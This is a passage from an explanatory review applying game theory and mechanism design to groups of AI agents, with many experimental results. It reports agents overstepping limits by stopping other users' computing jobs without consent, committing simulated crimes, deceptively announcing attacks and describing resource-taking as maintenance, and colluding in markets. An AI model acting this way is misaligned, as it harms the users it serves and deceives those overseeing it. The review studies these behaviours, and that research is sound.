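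A formal theory of blame did not predict the gap either. In 2025 Pavel Naumov and Jia Tao analysed diffusion of responsibility as a property of decisions. As Srinivasan and colleagues describe their definition, responsibility is diffused when several agents could each have prevented an outcome. Naumov and Tao's analysis also favours giving one agent authority over the result, but it concerns who had the power to prevent harm, while the experiment measured whether agents used that power. All eight coders could edit the shared files, whichever model they ran on, so the condition for diffusion appears to hold equally for Sonnet 4.6, whose teams lost 1 point, and Mythos Preview, whose teams lost 59. A theory that predicted this difference would need to include how likely an agent is to act outside its assigned task.

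### One agent for each user

Agents that work for different people are not a team in Marschak and Radner's sense, because their users want different things. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied 77 scenarios in which users' requests competed for something the users shared. In one arrangement, a single coordinator served everyone. In another, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could exchange messages. In effect, this compares a one-player model with a many-player model. The table gives average results as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

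| What the users shared | Model | One coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Machines that test code before a release | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| A clinic's calendar | Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth environment, personal assistants placed a group food order or made a group booking, and one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured that request about twice as often as separate agents did.

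Game theory predicts the direction of these results, since players who pursue separate goals can't be expected to maximise the total. A shared budget resembles a social dilemma, in which selfish agents take too much. GPT and Qwen agents behaved this way, stopping or shrinking other users' computing jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Opus 5 agents never did this, but they also fell far short of their coordinator.

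A more common problem with the computing budget was that agents did nothing. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6-sol agents acted at least once, compared with 10% and 25% in teams of sixteen. Agents also used tokens on jobs they never finished. In the code-testing environment, they rarely put the most valuable work first.

At the clinic, agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar by moving routine appointments. Some patients' details arrived over several calls. When Opus 5 teams failed to book one of these patients in time, at least one agent knew every relevant fact by the end in 80% of cases. Many agents booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Opus 5 agents successfully booked 81.0% of patients without direct messages, compared with 69.5% with them. This would contradict team theory but not game theory, in which extra information can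 do harm when players have different goals. However, the agents without direct messages still shared patient notes and a calendar, and nobody showed that conflicting interests caused the difference.

The personal assistants had a simpler problem with timing. In 94% to 99% of completed orders and bookings, the request had been sent to the agent that finalised the order, but it had reached that agent's working context in only 47% to 67%, because agents could check out before reading new messages.

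Different remedies worked in different environments:

- **Computing budget:** an extra agent that led the team and ranked jobs by value raised scores above the coordinator's with four or eight users, though not with sixteen.
- **Code testing:** Opus 5 agents that knew the release manager's priorities did about as well without a leader as with one.
- **Clinic:** instructions to book urgent patients the same day, use information from any caller and finish booking before ending the call raised Opus 5's success from 70.5% to 95.3%. That beat the coordinator's 84.3%, but the coordinator did not have these instructions.
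- **Personal assistants:** when the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases, 45.5% succeeded without any change. Letting only a leader check out gave 47.4%, and blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages gave 73.1%.

None of these remedies required payments or penalties, but several required someone with authority over the shared system. There may be no such person when the agents' users have nothing else in common.

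### One model for many users

In the opposite case, there are fewer decision-makers than there seem to be. If a few AI systems advise everyone in a market, their advice may matter more than the individuals who follow it. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case mathematically. Many people play the same game at once, and each does what one of a few providers advises. The providers are the players, because each chooses what share of its clients to send towards each action, with the aim of maximising their total payoff.

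If every provider advises people in only one role, such as buyers or sellers, the outcomes across the population in a single round are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game, including mixed ones. In the unequal matching pennies game used earlier, the providers could produce the equilibrium without anyone randomising. They would tell half of the people in Row's role to play Up and a tenth of those in Column's role to play Left, so that the proportions in the population match the equilibrium probabilities.

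The result holds because two clients in the same role never play each other. A provider's advice to one of them doesn't affect the others' payoffs, so the provider maximises their total payoff by recommending each client's best response, which is also what the clients would choose for themselves.

The result changes when a provider advises both roles, since its clients then meet one another. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, and suppose that one provider advises 90% of the people in each role and a rival advises the other 10%. If the rival's clients defect, the large provider's clients average

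- 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 if they all cooperate
- 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 2.3 if only those in one role cooperate
- 1 if they all defect.

The large provider therefore tells all its clients to cooperate. The small provider's clients mostly meet cooperators, so it tells them to defect, and they average 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. This is the only equilibrium, so mutual cooperation in most games is consistent with selfish play in a single round. This cooperation doesn't require evidential reasoning, because the provider causes both moves, as a designer does by installing one policy in two copies.

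A large share of clients is a disadvantage in this game because a small rival can exploit the cooperators. In a game that rewards people for making the majority choice, the larger provider does better. Shaki and colleagues also constructed a game in which a middle-sized provider does best, so market share alone doesn't predict who gains.

They prove a version of the folk theorem for repeated play. If providers are patient enough, they can come as close as they like to any average payoffs that the game can produce and that give each provider more than the minimum the others could force on it. They do so in an approximate equilibrium, where no provider can gain more than a small amount by changing its strategy alone. Cooperation becomes possible even when each provider advises only one role, but so do many other outcomes.

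Providers see what people do, but not whose advice they followed, so if too many people defect, it isn't obvious which provider to punish. The proof therefore has the providers take turns being inspected. The provider under inspection changes its advice in a few rounds, at random times that the others can't foresee. Suppose it advises 30% of the people in a role. If 35% of them depart from the agreed action, another provider must also have deviated, so the inspection moves on to the next provider. If departures never exceed 30% but happen more often than the tests should produce, the others punish the provider under inspection for a while.

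Shaki and colleagues present their model as a possible future, not a description of current systems. In the model, clients always obey and never change provider, and every provider knows the others' shares of clients. Today's assistants mostly try to help one user at a time. An assistant that gives each person the best advice for that person would recommend defection to both sides, even if it advised the whole population. So a shared model counts as a single player only if something, such as its training, makes it respond to its clients' combined results.

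### Predicting team performance from data

An analyst could avoid deciding who the players are by measuring many teams and fitting an equation. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* for 260 combinations of a model, a benchmark and one of five arrangements. The arrangements were a single agent, agents that worked separately, agents that debated as equals, agents that reported to a coordinator, and a hybrid of the last two. All had the same total budget for reasoning.

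Teams performed about the same as single agents on average, but results varied widely. On financial research, a coordinated team raised the success rate by 81%, because agents could study company filings, news and operations in parallel. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, separate agents lowered the success rate by 70%. A single agent could craft an item in three steps, and dividing those steps only created extra work.

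The regression predicts the success rate from the model's general ability, the number of agents and tools, how well a single agent does, and measures of coordination such as the number of messages. On combinations left out of the fitting, its R² was 0.373, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Another measure of ability raised this to 0.413.

Most of that accuracy has little to do with teamwork. A version with only ability, tools and number of agents reached 0.360 with four parameters, compared with 20 parameters in the full version. The coordination measures could hardly have added much, because each had one fixed value per arrangement, whatever the task, and so in effect they only labelled the five arrangements.

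The regression was better at ranking arrangements than at predicting success rates. It identified the best one for 87% of held-out combinations, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for a version based on ability alone. But those combinations came from the same six benchmarks as the data used to fit the regression. When Kim and colleagues tested three newer models on web browsing, the regression ranked the hybrid arrangement first every time and predicted 56% success. The hybrid's actual success rate was 39% to 44%, and for each model another arrangement did better, reaching 48% to 50%.

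Kim and colleagues report that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time, and consider this their most robust finding. The evidence is less solid than that suggests, because the equation's term for this effect is significant in the basic analysis (p = 0.004) but not after correcting for the data coming from only six benchmarks (p = 0.105). The term that remains significant shows only that systems succeed more often on tasks where single agents do well.

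The equation leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. The financial and planning tasks had complexity scores of 0.41 and 0.42, yet using teams greatly improved results on one and greatly worsened them on the other. The equation also has no term for who is responsible for what. It would give the same forecast for a sepsis team with a safety lead as for one without, since both have nine agents, the same model and the same tools. With Mythos Preview, the safety scores of those two teams differed by 79 points.

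## What group behaviour falls outside a model built on listed actions and payoffs?

If a safety lead turns out to matter, an analyst can add it to the model as a variable. Other omissions are harder to fix because a game cannot represent them. Two situations with the same players, actions, information and payoffs are the same game, so the theory must predict the same behaviour in both, even if they differ in other ways. This limit is separate from chaos, which can make a forecast fail even when the model is complete.

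Long before anyone ran similar experiments with AI agents, experiments with people challenged the view that listed actions and payoffs are enough to predict behaviour. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reviews cases in which people behaved differently when only the wording changed. For example, people cooperate at different rates in a Prisoner's Dilemma depending on whether the experimenter calls it "the community game" or "the Wall Street game". Assuming that players care about one another's payoffs doesn't explain this, and neither does replacing expected utility with another decision rule, as long as utility depends only on the outcome.

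### One state, three descriptions

The team behind the two-server experiment tested a similar effect in groups of AI agents. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, placed 17 agents on a circle. At each step, an agent read where the others were relative to itself and chose to move back, stay or advance (f = −1, 0 or 1). Its position x then changed to

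x + ω + K × f

where ω is a small drift of its own and K sets how far an action moves it. The agents had no memory, no goal and no instruction to synchronise.

The software described the others' positions in one of three ways. The first was a summary of the broad pattern in six numbers. The second was a histogram of the share of agents in each of 24 sections of the circle, with each section labelled by its centre. The third was the same histogram with each section labelled by its boundaries. The starting positions and rules of motion were the same for all three. The table shows how many of six runs ended with the agents closely aligned.

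| Description | GPT-5.4 mini, K = 0.08 | GPT-5.4 mini, K = 0.15 | Claude Haiku 4.5, K = 0.08 | Claude Haiku 4.5, K = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Histogram with centres | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Histogram with boundaries | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

Under the equation of motion, the group can stay together only if agents react consistently to being behind or ahead. The drifts ranged from −0.05 to 0.05, so the slowest agent had to make up 0.1 per step to keep pace with the fastest. On an action scale from −1 to 1, its average action must be 0.67 higher than the fastest agent's when K is 0.15, and 1.25 higher when K is 0.08. A description that weakens the agents' reaction to being behind or ahead can therefore break up the group.

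Comparing the two histograms is a better test of game theory than comparing either with the summary, because the histograms contain the same shares. The summary leaves out detail, and game theory already allows behaviour to depend on what players know. Ezaki and colleagues showed GPT 48 states from the runs, each in every description, and measured the distance between sets of action probabilities on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The probabilities differed by 0.29 on average between the two histograms, compared with 0.09 between repeated measurements of the same description.

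Changes that added no information about the others had similar effects. Putting the summary's six numbers in a table shifted GPT's responses by 0.15 on average, though it made no difference for 27 of the 48 states. Adding irrelevant text shifted its responses by 0.41. Claude and Gemini models also responded differently to different descriptions of the same state.

These results violate invariance, the assumption that a choice depends on the information an agent has and not on the form it comes in. But these tests measured single responses. In the populations, no GPT group aligned with either histogram, and the difference between Claude's two histograms could be due to chance. It is therefore still unknown whether form alone can determine if a group synchronises.

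### A role against a payoff table

The agents on the circle had no payoffs to maximise. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) gave its agents payoffs and, in some conditions, an identity that conflicted with them. Four agents played an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen, each with two actions. For instance, the industrialist could pollute or produce cleanly, and the activist could campaign or not. The payoffs made the green outcome a Nash equilibrium in 41 scenarios and the polluting outcome a Nash equilibrium in the other 12. The prompts varied in whether they described each role's motives and whether they included the full payoff table.

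When the prompt described motives, the agents almost never reached the polluting equilibrium, even with the payoffs in front of them. Without those descriptions, the shares of runs that reached an equilibrium were:

| Model | Green scenarios, payoffs hidden | Green scenarios, payoffs shown | Polluting scenarios, payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96% | 53% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 96% | 17% | 90% |
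| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 93% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 98% | 50% | 0% |

Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that identity suppresses behaviour that follows the payoffs. Their measure, the share of runs that reach the polluting equilibrium, exaggerates this effect because all four agents must choose the polluting option. One activist who always campaigns would bring the share to zero, even if the industrialist always followed the payoffs. Four agents that each independently followed the payoffs 90% of the time would reach the equilibrium in only 66% of runs.

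Removing the identities didn't make the models maximise their payoffs either. Showing the payoffs should also have helped them reach the green equilibrium, but it made three of the four models much worse at reaching it. Those three may have expected the other agents to act selfishly, or seeing a table of numbers may have prompted selfish choices.

The analyst's model failed in this experiment because it treated the numbers in the table as the agent's utility. The prompt also described the agent's motives, which conflicted with the table, and the model left them out. Adding the satisfaction of campaigning to the activist's payoff, as a game theorist might suggest, may not fix the problem, because a utility that fits one wording of the identity may not fit the next. When Manoranjan and Gaikwad reworded the identities in seven ways, the same scenario led to between 2.2 and 2.4 different outcomes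 on average. All four AI models tested are small and well behind today's best, and stronger models may give more weight to the table.

### Payoffs that depend on descriptions

One response is to let utility depend on how a situation is described. *Language-based Games* (Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass, 2013) starts from a language, a set of statements that might matter to the players, such as "Alice defects" or "Bob believes that Alice will defect". A situation is a complete and consistent set of these statements, and each player's utility assigns a number to every situation. If the language describes only actions, the result is an ordinary game. If it also includes the name of the game or the identity given in a prompt, utility can depend on those too.

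Their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma shows a drawback of this freedom. The payoffs are the same as earlier, except that each player dislikes confirming the other's low expectations. If Bob is certain that Alice will defect, she gets −1 for defecting whatever he does, and the same applies with the roles reversed.

This game has no Nash equilibrium. If Alice cooperates with some positive probability, Bob isn't certain that she will defect, because in equilibrium he knows her policy. The usual payoffs then apply, and she would do better never to cooperate. If she always defects, Bob is certain of it, so she gets −1 and would do better to cooperate, which pays at least 0. Nash's proof that an equilibrium exists doesn't apply, because the payoff jumps when Bob's certainty reaches 100%.

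The game also has no correlated equilibrium. A weaker solution concept, rationalisability, requires only that players respond best to their beliefs, believe that the others do so too, and so on. It rules out nothing here. Alice can reasonably cooperate if she thinks that Bob is sure she will defect, and defect if she thinks that he isn't.

Smoothing out the jump restores an equilibrium. Suppose that Alice's payoff from defecting falls steadily from its usual value to −1 as the probability d that Bob gives to her defecting rises from 0 to 1. If both players defect with probability d, then

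Cooperate: 3(1 − d)

Defect: (1 − d)(5 − 4d) − d

The two are equal when d is about 0.36, so there is an equilibrium in which each defects about 36% of the time. Whether the model gives a precise prediction or none therefore depends on how the same feeling is written down.

To forecast behaviour, an analyst needs a rule that assigns utilities to wordings before seeing how people or agents act. Capraro, Di Paolo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence*, tested such a rule on people in the dictator game, where one player divides some money and the other has no say. They collected 61 sets of instructions from earlier experiments and had GPT-4 rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how positive each set made it sound to keep everything, give half or give everything away. People tended to give more when the instructions made giving sound better relative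 to keeping, but the effect was small (pooled coefficient 0.08, 95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.13).

Because the rule is the same for all instructions, it can forecast behaviour under new ones, but it misses some real effects. In one of the experiments, people were less generous when the instructions called giving "boost" rather than "donate", yet GPT-4 rated the two versions identically. For AI agents, a rule would also have to take account of which model reads the description. Otherwise it could not have predicted that the summary would align GPT agents but not Claude agents.

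### Actions that nobody listed

A game can also leave out things that the agents are able to do. The standard example is the hide-and-seek experiment in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker et al., 2019). Teams of hiders and seekers learned by trial and error in a simulated arena with boxes and ramps, and got no direct reward for touching either. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters from the objects. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb into the shelters. Later, seekers used a ramp to get on top of a box and rode it to the shelter. OpenAI, which ran the experiment, said it had not known that its simulator allowed some of these strategies.

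The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and surfing is a long sequence of these listed actions. A Markov game built from the simulator's code would therefore include surfing, but it would be far too large to solve, and the practical way to find the strategy was to run the simulation. An analyst who reduced the list to running, chasing and hiding would have a much smaller game, but it would leave out surfing. The analyst would be wrong to assume that a list short enough to analyse covers everything that matters.

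Language-model agents can do things that even the full list of actions leaves out. In the two-server task, Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes refused the request instead of choosing A, B or waiting. Refusing and waiting both leave the job undone, but counting refusals as waiting would not let the model predict them in the last round. Waiting in that round earns an agent nothing, so the equilibrium gives it a probability of zero.

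In a larger case, the company Emergence AI ran five simulated worlds of language-model agents for up to 15 days in 2026. As Yetman (2026) reports in *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision*, the agents had to gather scarce energy under rules against theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. Gemini 3 Flash agents committed 683 recorded crimes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents committed none in their own world but some in a world shared with other models. Each group had only one world, so chance may explain part of the difference.

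The researchers had to define these crimes in order to count them, so an analyst could have listed them as possible actions even though the rules forbade them. The agents' town meetings are harder to capture in a list. Any agent could make a proposal, which passed if 70% of the others voted for it. Nobody can list every possible proposal in advance, and one that passes may change the game the agents are playing.

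### Players who don't know every move

Game theorists can model players who overlook some available actions. Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, use a game in which player A can stop, which gives both players 1, or continue. If A continues, B has two moves. The first gives A nothing and B 2, and the second gives A 2 and B 3. A continues if it knows about both moves, because B will choose the second, but stops if the second has never occurred to it. The usual test for a Nash equilibrium is whether A would change its action if it knew B's policy, but A can't consider a policy that contains a move it has never thought of.

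If A knows about the second move but assigns probability p to B being unaware of it, continuing is worth 2(1 − p) to A, so A continues if p is below 1/2. Two players who both know about the move can therefore end up with 1 each because A thinks B probably doesn't know about it.

To model players who may be unaware of some moves, Halpern and Rêgo use a collection of games, one for the modeller's view and one for each view that a player might hold. In a generalised Nash equilibrium, a player has a separate policy for each game it might believe it is playing, and each policy is a best response within that game. They prove that such an equilibrium always exists. If a player suspects that there is a move it hasn't thought of, the model represents that move as a "virtual move" with an estimated payoff, much as a chess program scores a position that it can't search further.

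The theory requires the modeller to know the full list of moves and which of them each player is aware of. It can therefore account for moves that players are unaware of, but not for moves that the modeller has missed. The modeller could add "something I haven't thought of" as a virtual move by the agents, but its probability and payoff would be guesses, and the model still wouldn't show what the agents were going to do.

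Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, objects that such an equilibrium may not last once the game is played. For example, a manager can do a job or delegate it, and knows of two things the worker might do. Delegating looks better whichever of these the worker does. But the worker takes a third option, which pays the worker 10 and the manager nothing. The manager, now aware of this option, will do the job personally next time. Schipper calls such games "self-destroying" because playing them sensibly changes how the players see them.

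Schipper proves that in every finite game of this kind, some course of sensible play leads to a point where nobody discovers anything new, and that an equilibrium there can last. The players may still be unaware of moves that play never reveals. Discovery has to stop in these games because the moves are limited, but agents that act by writing text have so many possible moves that a designer can't count on discovery ending in any useful time.

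### Talk

Messages between agents raise a separate problem, although game theorists have studied them for decades. Cheap talk consists of messages that don't directly affect payoffs, commit nobody to anything and can't be checked. In the standard analysis, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, a message means whatever a listener can infer from the fact that someone sent it. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that plans to defect still wants the other to cooperate, so every agent would promise to cooperate and a listener learns nothing from the promise. In the game of chicken, a driver who says "straight" can be credible, because if the other driver believes it and swerves, the first will want to go straight. But the game always has another equilibrium in which everyone ignores messages, so nobody has a reason to make them informative.

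Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, tested announcements in a game about a shared environment. Twenty GPT-5 mini agents built industry and armies for up to 40 rounds and could attack their neighbours. They all lost if they used up the biosphere, which their instructions wrongly suggested they could restore. In some runs, each agent could announce which neighbour, if any, it would attack in the next round.

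When the prompt didn't mention lying, 44% of announcements did not match what the agent then did. This rose to 65% when the prompt said that agents were allowed to lie. The agents rarely promised peace and then attacked (at most about 2% of announcements). More often, they threatened an attack and didn't carry it out, or named one target and attacked another. Announcements that named a different target from the one attacked doubled from 17% to 34% of the total when the prompt permitted lying.

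Bhandary and colleagues count every mismatch as a lie, which probably overstates deception. An agent might announce an attack in good faith and then call it off because its target has rearmed. Such changes of mind don't easily explain the increase, though, since they could happen with or without permission to lie.

Cheap-talk theory fits the form of this game well, because the announcements were non-binding, had no direct effect on payoffs and came from a fixed menu. But it doesn't predict the effect of permission to say one thing and do another. The agents could already do this, so the sentence granting permission added no action and changed no payoff, and the set of equilibria stays the same. Permission could have moved the agents from one equilibrium to another by changing what they expected of each other, but the theory doesn't predict in which direction.

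The announcements also reduced biosphere collapses from 40% of runs to 7%. But the average survival rate among agents fell from 65% to 35%, and attacks became slightly more frequent. These results don't contradict cheap-talk theory, which allows for effects in either direction, but nobody could have derived them from the payoffs alone.

Open conversation fits the theory less well than choices from a fixed list do. In the public goods experiment described earlier, a deceptive agent often described taking from the common resource as maintenance. A model with only two messages, "I will take" and "I won't take", can't represent that description. An analyst could treat every possible text as a message, but the theory treats messages as interchangeable labels, so swapping two of them throughout the game leaves the possible outcomes unchanged. Language models learn what words mean in training, so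 agents that had to say "trade" for "attack" and vice versa would probably behave differently. Text can also persuade a listener, suggest an action it hadn't considered or give it new instructions, whereas the theory assumes that a message affects its listener only through what it reveals about the sender's knowledge or plans.

### The prompt as part of the state

The most general way to extend a model built on listed actions and payoffs is to treat the text an agent reads as the state of the game. A language model turns a text into probabilities for what it writes next, so a policy defined on texts can represent the effects of any wording, identity or message. It can also include actions nobody thought of, because every possible reply is a text, but the modeller would still have to know what each reply does in the world.

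The naming game's table of memories was a small model of this type, but such tables soon become too large to measure. In the circle experiment, the 16 other agents can be spread over the 24 sections in about 38 billion ways, and that counts only one description of a very simple state. Ezaki and colleagues therefore fitted formulas that estimate an agent's action probabilities from features of the others' positions. They needed a separate formula for each description because agents responded differently when the same positions were described differently.

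All three formulas predicted responses to artificial states that the researchers had left out of the fitting. Predicting whole populations was harder, because the agents' own actions led them into states unlike those used in the fitting. Only the formula for the summary had data that covered these states well enough. A revised version of that formula improved the average forecast for new runs, though not for every outcome measured. The researchers had dropped the two histogram formulas before this test. To try a fourth description, a designer would have to measure the agents' responses again.

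## Can changed rules and incentives steer a group of AI agents?

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and works backwards to rules that would produce it. The designer chooses payments, penalties or what information the agents receive, then lets them pursue their own aims. A mechanism is incentive compatible if each agent does best for itself by acting as the designer intends. In the strong version, this holds whatever the other agents do. The weaker version guarantees it only if the others also act as intended, so the intended behaviour is a Nash equilibrium, but perhaps one of several.

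### A fine for defecting

Suppose that each defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma costs the defector a fine f.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 − f |
| **A defects** | 5 − f, 0 | 1 − f, 1 − f |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 − f by defecting, so cooperating is better when f is above 2. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 − f by defecting, so cooperating is better when f is above 1. Any fine above 2 therefore makes cooperation best whatever B does. Both agents then cooperate and nobody pays the fine.

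The fine must be larger when monitoring is imperfect. Suppose the designer catches a defection with probability p and wrongly fines a cooperator with probability r. With a fine of f, a defector then loses (p − r) × f more in fines than a cooperator on average, and this difference must exceed 2. If p is 0.5 and r is 0.1, the fine must be above 5, and an agent that always cooperates loses an average of more than 0.5 a round to mistaken fines.

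For the fine to work, the designer needs to know:

- the most that an agent can gain by defecting, or at least an upper limit on it
- how often the monitoring catches defectors and how often it blames cooperators
- which actions count as defecting, including any that the agents might invent
- whether the fine affects whoever chooses the agent's policy, and on the same scale as the other payoffs.

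The designer doesn't need to know how the agents reason or what they expect of one another. For example, a designer who knows only that the gain from defecting is below 10 can set the fine at 10. The last item on the list is the doubtful one for language models, because a description of an agent's motives could outweigh a payoff table in the same prompt.

### Paying agents for what they add

A designer who also trains the agents can replace their goals altogether. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, give each agent the group's result minus what the result would have been without that agent:

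Dᵢ = G(everyone) − G(everyone except i)

This is now called a difference reward. Agent i's action does not affect the second term, so any change of action that raises the agent's reward raises the group's result by the same amount.

Suppose a server has six places, and each agent's reward is the amount its job adds to G, the number of jobs finished. The sixth agent to send a job raises G from 5 to 6 and gets a reward of 1. A seventh would leave G at 6 and get 0, so it has no reason to join. If each agent were instead rewarded for finishing its own job, and a lottery filled the places, the seventh would join for a 6/7 chance of a reward, although the group would gain nothing.

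In the earlier task with nine agents and two servers, a job sent to server A adds to the total only if at most five of the other eight agents chose A, and a job sent to B only if at most one of them chose B. These two conditions are equally likely to hold when every agent chooses A with probability 0.74, which is the best common probability. Difference rewards would therefore recover the 0.11 of a job lost to selfishness, but not the 0.6 lost because identical agents can't take different roles, a problem that even private random numbers did not fully solve.

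Rewarding every agent with the whole group's result would align their goals just as well, but an agent in a large group could hardly tell how much of its reward came from its own choice. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, measured the difference in a version of the El Farol problem. Every week, 168 learning agents each picked one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with y visitors was worth y × exp(−y/6) to the group, a value that peaks at six visitors.

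| What each agent received | Group reward in week 2,000 |
|---|---|
| Difference reward | 13.05 |
| The whole group reward | 6.01 |
| An equal share of its own night's value | 3.25 |

An equal share of a night's value is worth exp(−y/6) when y agents attend. This is always larger on a quieter night, so the agents spread out to about 24 a night and overcrowded all seven. With difference rewards, six nights had six visitors each and the other 132 agents all went on the seventh. None of those 132 had a reason to move, because a seventh visitor would have lowered a good night's value from 2.21 to 2.18. Agents that each received the whole group reward also eventually reached the best arrangement, but they took about 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents with difference rewards.

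The best arrangement for the group left 132 agents with a night worth almost nothing. That may be acceptable for data packets, but people would probably switch assistants if theirs always got the bad night.

The designer must also be able to work out what would have happened without a given agent. This is easy for a server and harder for a team of language models, because deleting one agent's message changes what all the later agents read. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proposes removing an agent's contribution while keeping the other agents fixed. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove that deletion can bias the result in a way that more data doesn't correct. They instead replace a message with alternatives the same agent might have written, and rerun the rest of the team's work for each one. This gives an unbiased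 estimate if the record contains everything that affects later behaviour.

In a two-agent team, ranking alternative messages using four reruns of each gave a correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on sixteen reruns. The correlation was 0.29 when a model trained to predict each message's value did the ranking. A team trained with the rerun method scored 8.28 points higher on a set of mathematics problems than one trained with the stronger of two existing methods.

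### Steering agents that learn

When the agents belong to other people, the designer can't rewrite their goals but may be able to pay them. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies a mediator that watches agents play the same game for T rounds and can pay them extra but can't fine them. The mediator knows the game and a limit on the agents' regret, but nothing else about how they learn.

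Their method suits the stag hunt well. Suppose that two hunters have settled on hare, which pays them 3 each, although they would get 4 each if both hunted stag. A hunter who hunts stag alone gets 1. The mediator offers each hunter a small bonus α for choosing stag, plus 2 if the other hunter chooses hare. Stag then pays 4 + α if the other hunter also chooses it and 3 + α if not, while hare still pays 3. Stag is therefore better whatever the other hunter does, and once both hunt it, the mediator pays each of them only α.

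Choosing hare now costs a hunter at least α a round compared with always choosing stag. If its regret over all T rounds is at most R, it can choose hare in at most R/α of them. The average payment to each hunter is then at most

α + 2R/(αT)

A smaller bonus reduces the payments to the hunters but lets them choose hare in more rounds. With 10,000 rounds, a regret limit of √T = 100 and α = 0.1, the hunters choose hare at most 10% of the time and receive at most 0.3 a round each. With 100 million rounds and α = 0.01, these limits fall to 1% and 0.03.

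The average payment shrinks, but the limit on total payments to each hunter rises from 3,000 to 3 million. Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget is enough for every group of low-regret agents. A regret limit of √T allows the agents' total loss from mistakes to grow over time, so they could avoid stag until the budget ran out. The proof concerns the worst case, and ordinary learning algorithms might well keep choosing stag once they had started.

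In general, both the average payment and the distance from the target shrink in proportion to T^(−1/4), so halving them takes 16 times as many rounds. Games with several stages are harder if the mediator sees only the moves the agents actually make. In some of these games, the cap on the payment per round has to rise with the number of rounds.

The target must also be an equilibrium of the original game. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of a single Prisoner's Dilemma, so the mediator would have to keep paying each agent at least 2 in every round. A fine achieves the same result at no cost, but only if the designer can take money from the agents.

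Later work drops the assumption that the mediator knows the agents' payoffs. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) shows how to infer those payoffs from how learning agents respond to payments. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) combines this inference with steering when the mediator sees only each round's outcome. The agents approach the mediator's preferred correlated equilibrium at a rate of about T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds. Average payments fall only as T^(−1/8), so halving them takes about 256 times as many rounds. The mediator labels the rounds, and the agents must have low regret within each label separately.

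Language models that don't update their weights may not have low regret. In the road experiment described earlier, warned copies of GPT-5.4 mini stayed on the crowded road even though they would have done better by switching. The theorems guarantee nothing about such agents, and only an experiment could show whether a payment would change their behaviour.

### Published penalties in a market

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested penalties on pairs of language models that ran competing firms. Each firm chose how much of two products to make, and prices fell as total output rose (a Cournot market). Two firms can collude in such a market by each specialising in one product and leaving the other to its rival. The researchers graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe) by how far specialisation and concentration exceeded their levels in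 the Nash equilibrium of a single round.

They compared three sets of rules. The first had no restrictions, and the second added a written ban on collusion to the prompt. The third was a "governance graph", a published list of the states a firm can be in and the events that move it from one to another. A program monitored output. It first warned a firm, then fined it 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and finally suspended it from the market. Firms could regain good standing by making both products for several rounds. They ran each set of rules 90 times, split equally among six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

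| Rules | Average grade | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 50% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44% |
| Governance graph | 1.82 | 6% |

The governance graph lowered the average collusion grade in all six pairings. The written ban had no reliable effect, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93). Mixed pairs colluded about as much as identical ones, which is a reason for caution about Keppo and colleagues' proposal that policymakers disrupt collusion by encouraging competing firms to use different algorithms.

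Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain their result with the same logic as the fine in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Collusion is unprofitable if the probability of a penalty times its size is at least as large as the extra profit from colluding. But firms that worked this out in advance would never have incurred a penalty, and the program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines. At least one penalty or warning occurred in 81 of the 90 runs.

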